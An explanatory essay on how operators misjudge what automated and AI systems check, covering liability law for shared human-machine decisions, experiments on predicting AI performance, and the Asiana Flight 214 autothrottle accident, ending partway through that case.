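# Mismatched expectations between people and AI systems in shared decisions, and who is found at fault

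## What operators expect of a system and how the law assigns fault

People and automated systems now make many decisions together. For example, software sorts a scan before a doctor reads it, and a car steers while its driver watches the road. The operator is the person who works with the system and should supervise it or act on its output. The provider is the company that makes or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or an airline, that uses it and sets the operator's working conditions. Disputes over fault can begin when someone misunderstands the system's scope, meaning what it checks or controls and under which conditions. If the operator and the system's developers each leave the same check to the other, neither catches the error. They then dispute whether the operator was careless or the provider designed, described or sold the system badly.

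In an invented case, a hospital pharmacy uses a tool to check its dosing sheets before a pharmacist signs them. A patient has written 154, their weight in pounds, in a box on the admission form labeled in kilograms. The drug's dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, so the tool calculates 1,540 milligrams. It shows a green tick because this is below the drug's maximum dose of 2,000 milligrams. Its developers didn't design it to check the unit because they expected the pharmacist to have already verified the weight. The pharmacist sees the tick and assumes the tool has verified the weight. The patient weighs 70 kilograms and should have received 700 milligrams, but gets more than twice that.

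### Breakdown, scope gap, missed signal

This failure was a scope gap, meaning that the tool correctly did the calculation its developers had written, but the item that mattered was outside its scope. Two other kinds of failure could have hurt the same patient. In a breakdown, the tool fails at its own job. For example, a corrupted file might change the ceiling from 2,000 to 20,000, so that the tool passes a dose it should have stopped. In a missed signal, the tool does display its limit, perhaps in small grey type under the tick reading "weight not verified", but the pharmacist does not take it in. Ordinary testing would probably catch the corrupted file but not the scope gap, because the tool passes every test of what it is meant to do.

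Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, draw similar distinctions. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) separate basic failures, such as a dead sensor, from design-induced ones, where the equipment runs as programmed in a situation its designers did not foresee. One of their examples is an airliner's cockpit door that opens automatically when cabin pressure fails. In a real pressure loss, it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. They also describe coordination failures, in which operators cannot see what the automation is responding to, and failures in which several automated functions interfere with one another. According to the abstract of *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing,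 whether the automation has failed or "performs as designed". On that view, many missed signals are first a problem with the design, and only then with the operator.

Real accidents mix the three. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor fed a wrong angle to a system called MCAS, which then pushed the nose down as programmed. According to van Paassen and colleagues, designers and test pilots had counted on the crew to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist procedure, but the pilots were busy diagnosing the many other alarms that the sensor fault had set off. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, summarises earlier work that stresses how limited documentation and training left the pilots with an incomplete understanding of the aircraft, including how to switch off the faulty control.

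The scope of a chatbot or an image model can change with the wording of each request, and no manual can list the limits that the wording creates. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signals they could otherwise have reported. It argues that clinicians are unlikely to notice the omission on their own, an inference from older research on how clinicians defer to automated advice.

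### Where expectations come from

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. The pharmacist's mental model included the belief that a tick covers the weight. Such beliefs can come from several sources. Documents state the intended use, the purpose for which a provider supplies a system or a regulator clears it, but an operator may never open them. Training can teach limits that are hard to find in the documents, yet drivers often learn what their car's assistance features do from the written notes to a software update, with no exam, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. A product's name and advertising can suggest that it does more than its manual says. Past experience also shapes expectations, even when it was with a different machine. At least one study that Kahn and colleagues cite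 found that drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust in it over to other systems. After enough correct alarms, an operator comes to read silence as "all clear", even on matters the system never examined.

An operator whose mental model is wrong may experience an automation surprise, in which the system acts, or fails to act, in a way the operator did not expect. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* credits the term to Sarter and colleagues and links such surprises to fatal crashes. A surprise at least alerts the operator, but the pharmacist got no such alert.

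Over-reliance means depending on a system for something it gets wrong or does not check. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat it as something people do, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. People may rely on a system because they trust it, but also to save time or cut their workload. The distinction matters for assigning fault. One pharmacist wrongly believes that the tool checks units, while another knows it does not but signs anyway because forty sheets are waiting. Both over-rely, but only the first has misunderstood the tool. Ibrahim and colleagues find that definitions across several fields mostly describe the first case, an unintended failure that results from misaligned trust or expectations.

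*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses narrower definitions, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These suit an experiment in which every answer is right or wrong, but they fit the pharmacy case poorly because the tick was accurate about the one thing it covered. The older terms "omission error" and "commission error" work better. The pharmacist made an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. The British Post Office scandal, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, looks like a commission error on a very large scale, since a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault.

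### Negligence: the claim against the operator

If the patient sues in the United States, the claim falls under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. Most tort law is state law, so the details vary by state.

Against the pharmacist, the obvious claim is negligence: failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, causing harm to someone to whom he or she owed that care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, gives the elements that a plaintiff must ordinarily prove:

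- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Drivers owe other road users reasonable care, while doctors generally owe patients the stricter standard that prevails in the medical community.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that duty.
- **Harm.** The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, which matters when a system destroys records and nobody gets hurt.
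- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is direct enough. Typically a defendant answers only for injuries that he or she could reasonably have anticipated.

An employer may also be liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, so the hospital that deployed the system would probably be a defendant too.

The pharmacist's expectation matters mainly in deciding whether there was a breach. The mistake may not have been careless if a careful pharmacist with the same training and the same screen would also have believed that the tick covered the weight, but it was a breach if a careful pharmacist would have known better. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, expects courts to be fairly demanding of professionals, who must understand their tools well enough to meet their duty of care while using them. Otherwise,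 Selbst argues, they could escape that duty by buying a more advanced computer and leaving the manufacturer to pay.

However, Selbst writes that no theory of negligence assigns liability where more care could not have prevented the harm. AI tools often look for patterns that people cannot recognise, which makes their individual errors hard to foresee or detect, and Selbst worries that injured people will therefore keep losing negligence cases. This worry seems strongest for errors inside an opaque model. It applies less to gaps in what a tool like the pharmacy's covers, because the developers knew what they had left out and could have told the pharmacist.

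### Product liability: the claim against the provider

The patient would sue the provider under product liability law, where liability depends on whether the product was defective. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) sorts defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specification, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful it was. A file corrupted in one hospital's copy before delivery might qualify. For design and warning defects, many courts in practice apply a standard close to negligence, even when they call it strict liability.

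Courts judge a design by one of two tests, or a blend of them. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary users expect. Under the risk-utility test, which most states now favour in some form, a design is defective if removing a foreseeable danger would have brought safety benefits greater than the cost of the change. The pharmacy tool's developers could have made staff choose between pounds and kilograms at almost no expense. Because the danger must be foreseeable, the risk-utility test also depends on what the provider should have expected of the operator. In the pharmacy case, the issue is whether the developers should have guessed that a pharmacist would read one tick as covering the whole sheet.

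Juries have decided who is at fault when people misjudge much simpler machines. The Congressional Research Service describes *Ford Motor Co. v. Bartholomew*, in which a car's transmission could appear to be in "Park" without having fully engaged. The car rolled backwards and severely injured its driver. The jury attributed the driver's mistake to the defect and found for the driver in negligence, on the ground that the defect would have lulled a reasonably prudent person into a "false sense of security".

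Failure to warn is the claim that a maker did not adequately tell users of a danger or limit. Makers generally need not warn of obvious dangers or limits. For others, courts weigh how severe the danger is, how likely the warning is to catch the attention of foreseeable users, and what a better warning would cost. In *Carruth v. Pittway Corporation*, a fatal fire broke out two days after a smoke detector was installed in a pocket of "dead air" near the ceiling, where smoke does not easily reach. The maker's pamphlet mentioned dead air, but within seven pages of small, tight print that gave little emphasis to any one danger. The court held that a jury could find the warning inadequate. The same objection would apply to the grey line under the pharmacy's green tick.

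Statements in manuals and sales talk can also bind a provider more directly. When a manufacturer makes a claim about a product and the buyer reasonably relies on it, the buyer may sue for breach of warranty without proving negligence. In *Forbes v. General Motors Corp.*, the owner's manual said that the air bag would deploy in an accident, but the air bag did not deploy. The applicable state law did not require the plaintiff to show a defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, still lists negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty as the main causes of action.

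It is unclear how well any of this suits AI. Lawyers dispute whether an AI system counts as a "product", and according to an article in Lawfare, users' own behaviour often contributes to AI harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it uncertain whether existing liability rules are adequate, partly because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts add a malfunction doctrine to negligence, like the one in product liability for products that fail at their plainly intended function. That could help someone harmed by a malfunction, but it probably wouldn't help the pharmacy's patient, because the tool did what its developers intended.

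### One misunderstanding, several defendants

At trial, the hospital's and the provider's lawyers would argue over the pharmacist's belief that the tool checked weight. The provider would produce the page of the manual that excludes weight from the tool's checks and ask why a trained pharmacist had not read it. The hospital would show the jury the screen, with its large green tick at the top of the sheet, and argue that anyone would have believed the same. Both sides may be right, because the pharmacist can have been careless in believing it and the provider careless in letting the belief arise.

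Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage, as a Miami jury did between a driver and the carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Suppose the patient's damages are $200,000, and the jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the pharmacist, 40 percent to the provider and 10 percent to the patient, who entered their weight in pounds in a box meant for kilograms. The patient recovers $180,000. The hospital owes $100,000 of that for the pharmacist, its employee, and the provider owes $80,000. In some states, a plaintiff whose own share passes a threshold such as 50 percent recovers nothing, and in a few, any fault by the plaintiff bars recovery. Where joint and several liability applies, the patient may collect the full $180,000 from either defendant.

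The percentages would change with the evidence about what people expected of the tool. The provider's share of the fault would likely go up if its sales staff had told the hospital that the tool "checks the whole sheet", and the pharmacist's share would likely go up if the hospital had trained its pharmacists on the weight problem a month earlier.

### Liability, probable cause and blame

A finding of legal liability means that someone must answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. The National Transportation Safety Board (2022), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, instead determines one or more "probable causes" to prevent future accidents. Under its regulations, investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties, and they do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for investigating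 air accidents, likewise makes prevention the sole objective.

US law also separates the two in court. The U.S. Code bars every part of a Board accident report from evidence in a civil suit for damages over that accident, and the federal regulations in the eCFR state that the report includes the probable cause. An investigator can therefore list a pilot's misunderstanding among the causes of a crash without finding the pilot negligent, and a jury that later hears the damages case should not see the report.

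The public follows no set procedure when it assigns blame. People can blame an operator who had little control over the failure, whom the researcher Madeleine Elish describes as being in a moral crumple zone, and they can also blame the machine. Kahn and colleagues observe that Americans usually hold drivers responsible for crashes, yet often blame the software once a car is partly automated. A statement about causes can also become a statement about blame as people repeat it. In 2016 the US road-safety regulator wrote, in a line that Selbst quotes, that 94 percent of crashes "can be tied to a human choice or error". Kahn and colleagues reproduce a passage in which David Zipper of MIT criticises agencies and news outlets for presenting those crashes as "solely due to human error".

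## Experiments on how people predict what an AI system can do

The pharmacist who trusted the green tick had probably seen the tool be right many times and assumed it would be right in other cases too. Nobody can try a system on every task, so most operators watch it succeed or fail on a few and infer how it will do on others. This works well with human colleagues, since someone who can adjust a dose for a failing kidney can almost certainly convert pounds to kilograms. Experiments show that people reason about AI systems in much the same way, and that this reasoning often misleads them.

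### Judging AI by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, describe how people reason about one another's ability. People assume that more able people succeed more often and that everyone succeeds less often on harder tasks. They therefore take success on a hard task as a sign of high ability and expect easier tasks to go well too. They take failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability and expect harder tasks to go badly. They learn little from success on an easy task or failure on a hard one, because most people would have done the same.

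Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people apply this reasoning to AI. They collected 414 questions from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard people found each one. ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the human test-takers, but whether it got a question right was unrelated to how hard people found it. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person, and paid both groups for accurate predictions.

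On average, participants expected ChatGPT to score 80 percent, which was nearly right. But they predicted its performance on individual questions poorly, because they expected too much of it on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Predictions about ChatGPT explained 0.2 percent of the variation in its results, compared with 39 percent for predictions about people. A single correct answer raised participants' expectations more when the question was hard, whether they were judging a person or ChatGPT.

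Dreyfuss and Raux do not assume that people are wrong to predict an AI system's performance from how hard humans find a task, since this is a sensible first guess about an unfamiliar machine. But it can still be costly. In their mathematical model, a firm chooses between a worker and an AI system for one easy task and one hard task. The firm never settles on using AI for only one of them, even when that would be most profitable. If AI seems much better at one task, the firm concludes that it must be better at both.

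People also project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted an AI system's choices in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose.

### The human generalization function

People who see a model's response to one question form a belief about whether it will answer another correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this inference the human generalization function.

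They use an example to show why a better model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model learns to give it only arithmetic. A user who tries the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. If it gets equal numbers of each kind, the more capable model answers a third of its questions wrong, while the less capable one answers none wrong.

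To measure how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions, and the dataset holds 18,972 examples. For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs for which they would. That model predicted changes fairly well, which suggests that people generalize in consistent ways. The small model also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

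The researchers then compared these predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. A model scored higher if people were predicted to believe the answers it got right and doubt the ones it got wrong. The researchers could give wrong answers more weight to represent users for whom mistakes have serious consequences. With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With weights suited to a user who demands 99 percent confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

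That reversal attracted attention, but the gap is narrow and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The level of the scores seems more important. At the 99 percent setting, the score is close to how much people doubted, on average, the answers that were wrong. Scores between 0.38 and 0.39 therefore mean that, whichever model they had watched, people would on average have put the chance that a wrong answer was right at a little over 60 percent.

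Some of the model failures in the survey now look dated. Respondents who saw Llama-2, a 2023 model, correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a line of basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Current models rarely make that kind of mistake, though they fail at other tasks that people find easy.

### Learning the error boundary

An operator with a perfect mental model of a system would know its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe such a mental model as a function that marks every possible input as one to trust or not. Real users build a rough version of it over many interactions, and the researchers report that even this can greatly improve the joint results of a person and a system. They are concerned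 that an updated system may be more accurate overall and still make new errors where users had learned to trust the old one.

How much operators gain from knowing when an AI system fails depends on whether the pattern of failures is simple enough to learn. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers deliberately built faults into AI players of a combat game. One player stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the participant had an odd number of marines. Participants who worked this out could use their own units to draw enemies away from that corner and keep using the AI without triggering the fault. The researchers concluded that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

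Unprompted, people seem slow to work out in detail what an AI system can and can't do. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing contrary evidence.

### Easy questions that current models miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers calculated single-try accuracy, the share of answers that were right, and a much stricter consistency score. To count as consistent on a family, a model must answer all four versions correctly four times each, giving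 16 answers without a miss.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Some of this drop occurs because small error rates add up over 16 tries. If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors fell at random, it would complete only about 49 percent of families without a miss (0.956 to the 16th power). It did much better because its errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got wrong on only some tries.

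An operator would struggle to learn either pattern. A spot check can easily miss an intermittent error. A permanent error shows up only if the operator asks that exact version of the question, since failing one version barely predicted failing the others. Among the top 12 models, between 61 and 85 percent of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls such imperfections "local" and "opaque", because small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one in ways that are hard to foresee.

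How hard people found these questions was a misleading guide to how hard models found them. People did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Models almost always solved logical deductions, which people found hardest, but were relatively poor at counting objects and reading text in images.

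These figures probably overstate the contrast between people and models in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had failed. People tried one question per family and were 90.8 percent accurate, below the single-try accuracy of the best models. Nobody measured how consistent people were. The benchmark is good evidence that strong models still have gaps in unexpected places, but it cannot show how often an operator will encounter one.

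### From solving a problem to checking it

Suppose the hospital replaces its dosing tool with a general-purpose chatbot, and a pharmacist thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would solve 80 percent of hard problems and 99 percent of easy ones, and a weak system would solve 20 percent of hard problems and 80 percent of easy ones. The pharmacist tries the chatbot on three hard problems about patients with failing kidneys, and it solves all three. A strong system is four times as likely as a weak one to solve each hard problem, so the three successes raise the odds that the chatbot is strong from even to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4). The error rate that the pharmacist expects on easy problems falls from about 10 percent to just over 1 percent.

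This reasoning would be sound for a human colleague. The pharmacist now photographs a handwritten admission form, on which a patient has again written 154 in the box for kilograms, and asks the chatbot for the dose. The chatbot might misread the handwriting, and its success with questions about kidneys is weak evidence that it won't. Setting it to reason for longer might not help much. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on questions about images.

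The chatbot might also read 154 correctly, multiply it by the dose per kilogram and answer without mentioning that the weight looks odd. It might well have spotted the problem if the pharmacist had asked whether the form made sense. But the pharmacist asked only for a dose, and such a narrow request can lead to the omissions described in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Even a perfect record on hard problems would not justify the pharmacist's move from believing that the chatbot could catch a wrong unit to believing that it has checked for one.

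Experiments have mostly measured what people believe an AI system can do. Vafa and colleagues, and Dreyfuss and Raux, asked participants how likely a system was to answer correctly, and a participant can give a high estimate without believing that the system verified anything. Few experiments seem to have directly tested whether people think a tool has checked its facts, sources or calculations, although that belief is the most likely to matter in a dispute over who should have caught an error.

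### Showing how confident the system is

One remedy is to show people the system's confidence in each answer. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these partly indicate whether it is right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information the text fails to convey. They showed 301 participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The multiple-choice questions covered academic and professional subjects in which most participants had no training, and the short-answer questions were trivia.

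When given the models' ordinary explanations, participants generally overestimated how accurate the multiple-choice answers were. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and found that participants had given the correct one a higher confidence rating only 59 to 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time.

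The researchers then varied the explanations, which came in three lengths and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants who had read the ordinary explanations. The matched wording therefore changed predictions about individual answers, not only general trust. However, it did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions.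 Without knowledge of the subject, they could suspect that an answer was wrong but could not supply the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. A pharmacist who can look up a dose or phone the ward would probably benefit more from wording that signals doubt.

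A display of a model's confidence is only as useful as the confidence estimates behind it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing a model's average error rate from knowing which answers are wrong. A model that is right 75 percent of the time could label every answer "75 percent sure" and be perfectly accurate on average, but the operator would not know which answers to check. According to the paper's review of earlier work, models' confidence on realistic factual questions ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one about 70 to 85 percent of the time. In one of the paper's examples, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of the model's correct answers.

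The problem becomes more serious when a model carries out a task in many steps as an agent. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that an agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help. An overconfident agent may skip a check without showing the operator an answer they could question.

### Explaining how the system works

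Another remedy is to teach operators about the system. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, and the rest watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter with the assistant, which offered up to five suggestions at a time. The researchers had arranged for two of every five suggestions to contain a grammar or spelling mistake.

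Viewers of the longer video did better than the other group on questions about how the assistant functioned. However, their finished letters contained more errors per word, a moderate difference, and they accepted more faulty suggestions for the length of their letters. The researchers had expected them to catch more mistakes. These viewers also rated the assistant as easier to use, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

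This is a single small experiment, and a pilot with eight people had a result in the opposite direction. In the pilot, 11 percent of the suggestions accepted by people who got the fuller explanation were faulty, compared with 22 percent for the others. Native English speakers made up 42 percent of the group with the longer video and 67 percent of the other group, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the result. The experiment suggests that understanding how a system works did not make people better at supervising it, but it is not enough evidence to conclude that explanations make people careless.

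Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, leading people to trust it too much. Viewers of the longer video may also have misunderstood what they were told about the platform filtering suggestions before displaying them. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but a viewer could easily have assumed that it removed mistakes too. That would be a scope gap like the pharmacist's, created by a true statement about the system. This misunderstanding can't fully explain the result, because participants in both groups told interviewers that they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions.

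The videos explained how suggestions arose and how to steer them, but didn't list what the assistant would miss. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a plain statement of limits, such as "this tool does not check grammar", would have helped. Participants also weren't asked to predict how often suggestions would be wrong, so the only change in opinion detected was the tentative one in ease of use. Such ratings may reveal little about a system. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) questioned people before and after they used a chatbot for tasks such as generating an image, and reports that their evaluations reflected expectations more than performance.

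### Practice with failures

People can also learn from watching a system fail. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 participants ten rounds each of three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

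This practice changed people's predictions, but slowly. Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have given their starting beliefs and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They also had feedback after every round, which few operators get at work. A pharmacist, for example, may never find out that a signed dosing sheet was wrong.

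Participants also applied what they had learned about the AI to tasks where it was not relevant. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict because participants were dealing with the same assistant throughout and did not know that the accuracies were unrelated. Even reasonable carry-over can mislead people, however, when they use one chat window for grammar correction, travel plans and picture reading, and the AI's error rates on these tasks are very different.

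Participants let the AI assistant answer for them more often when they believed it was more accurate, while confidence in their own ability made them less likely to do so. Before seeing any of its answers, participants who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire expected the assistant to be more accurate than lower scorers did.

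## Asiana Flight 214 and pilots' understanding of the autothrottle

The participants in those experiments had little or no training in the systems they judged. Airline pilots train on each type of aircraft and pass tests before they carry passengers in it. Even so, from the late 1980s on, researchers who studied pilots in automated cockpits kept finding gaps in their knowledge of what the automation would do.

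### Research on automation surprise

In 1989 the aviation researcher Earl Wiener reported that pilots of automated airliners often asked what the equipment was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, added complaints from their own studies of pilots, such as "How did I get into this mode?"

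A mode is a setting that changes how the equipment responds. The same button can start a climb in one mode and a descent in another, so a pilot who is mistaken about the mode can do something sensible and get a bad result. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that such mode errors are a particular problem in airliners because several systems each have their own modes, and a mode can change without a direct command, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude.

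Woods and Sarter found the risk of an automation surprise greatest when three conditions converge:

- The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew.
- The crew's mental model of the system has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

Crews generally discovered their mistake when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through an altitude where they expected it to level off, rather than from the cockpit displays. By then they might have little time to recover.

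For their 1993 report, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the type in regular service, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, and the researchers inserted events and questions to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. On seven less routine tasks, more than 14 of the 20 showed deficiencies.

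For one of these tasks, the researchers asked each pilot, just before takeoff, how they would abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which control engine power. During takeoff in the 737-300, it drives the levers forward to takeoff power. Below 64 knots, if a pilot pulls the levers back and lets go, the autothrottle moves them forward again. At 64 knots it enters a hold mode and leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. A pilot aborting at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle, while a pilot aborting at 80 knots can just pull the levers back.

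Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back, reversing the engines' thrust and braking, but did not mention the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised they had left this out, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand "just in case". Only four pilots disconnected it without prompting, and one of those thought doing so was merely standard procedure.

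The test asked pilots about an aborted takeoff but did not have them perform one. Holding the levers back would have worked, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would think to hold them. Experience made a major difference on only three tasks in the scenario, and the aborted takeoff was not one of them. Pilots seldom abort a takeoff at such a low speed, so years of ordinary flying might never correct the mistake.

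The displays did not help much either. Only five pilots could name the two main mode indications they should see during takeoff. When the researchers cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the instrument that had stopped showing the guidance.

### The approach to San Francisco

The aborted takeoff was dangerous because the autothrottle was still moving the levers when the pilots assumed it would not. Twenty years later, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 made the opposite mistake, expecting the autothrottle to move the levers when it did not. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 291 passengers died.

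The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces long extracts from the full report that follow the approach almost second by second.

The pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flight hours, but he was new to the 777. He had flown it in service for 33.5 hours, always with an instructor, according to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014). The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a first officer watched from a seat behind them. The weather was clear, but the airport's glideslope, a radio signal that marks the correct descent path, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent visually. The trainee had never flown a visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator, and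 he found it stressful, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides from the board meeting.

Air traffic control asked the crew to maintain 180 knots until they were five nautical miles from the airport. The crew managed the descent poorly, and at the five-mile point the aircraft was about 400 feet above the normal path. They now had to lose height and speed at the same time.

According to the flight data, someone then selected a mode called flight level change. The trainee later remembered considering it as a way to descend faster, but he did not remember whether he had pressed the button. Flight level change takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. The trainee had just set 3,000 feet, the planned altitude for a go-around, in which a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it started to climb. The nose rose, and the autothrottle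 moved the thrust levers forward.

About three seconds later, the trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. In flight level change, overriding the autothrottle by moving the levers by hand switches it to a mode called HOLD, in which its motors lose power and the levers stay wherever the pilot leaves them. The levers stayed at idle for more than a minute.

The word HOLD appeared at the top of both pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three men noticed. Lacagnina reports that this did not surprise the NTSB, because studies show that pilots often miss such changes, especially unexpected ones. Albright, who criticizes the crew in other respects, points out that the word competes with a lot of other information on the display.

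The crew then came close to switching automatic speed control back on by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, a display that shows where to point the nose. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both off during a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Boeing's flight manuals did not mention this practice, according to the NTSB's slides. With the autopilot disconnected, having both flight directors off at once would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode, which would have held the target of 137 knots. The instructor turned off only the trainee's, so the autothrottle did not return to speed mode.

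The timings below come from Albright's extracts and the slides.

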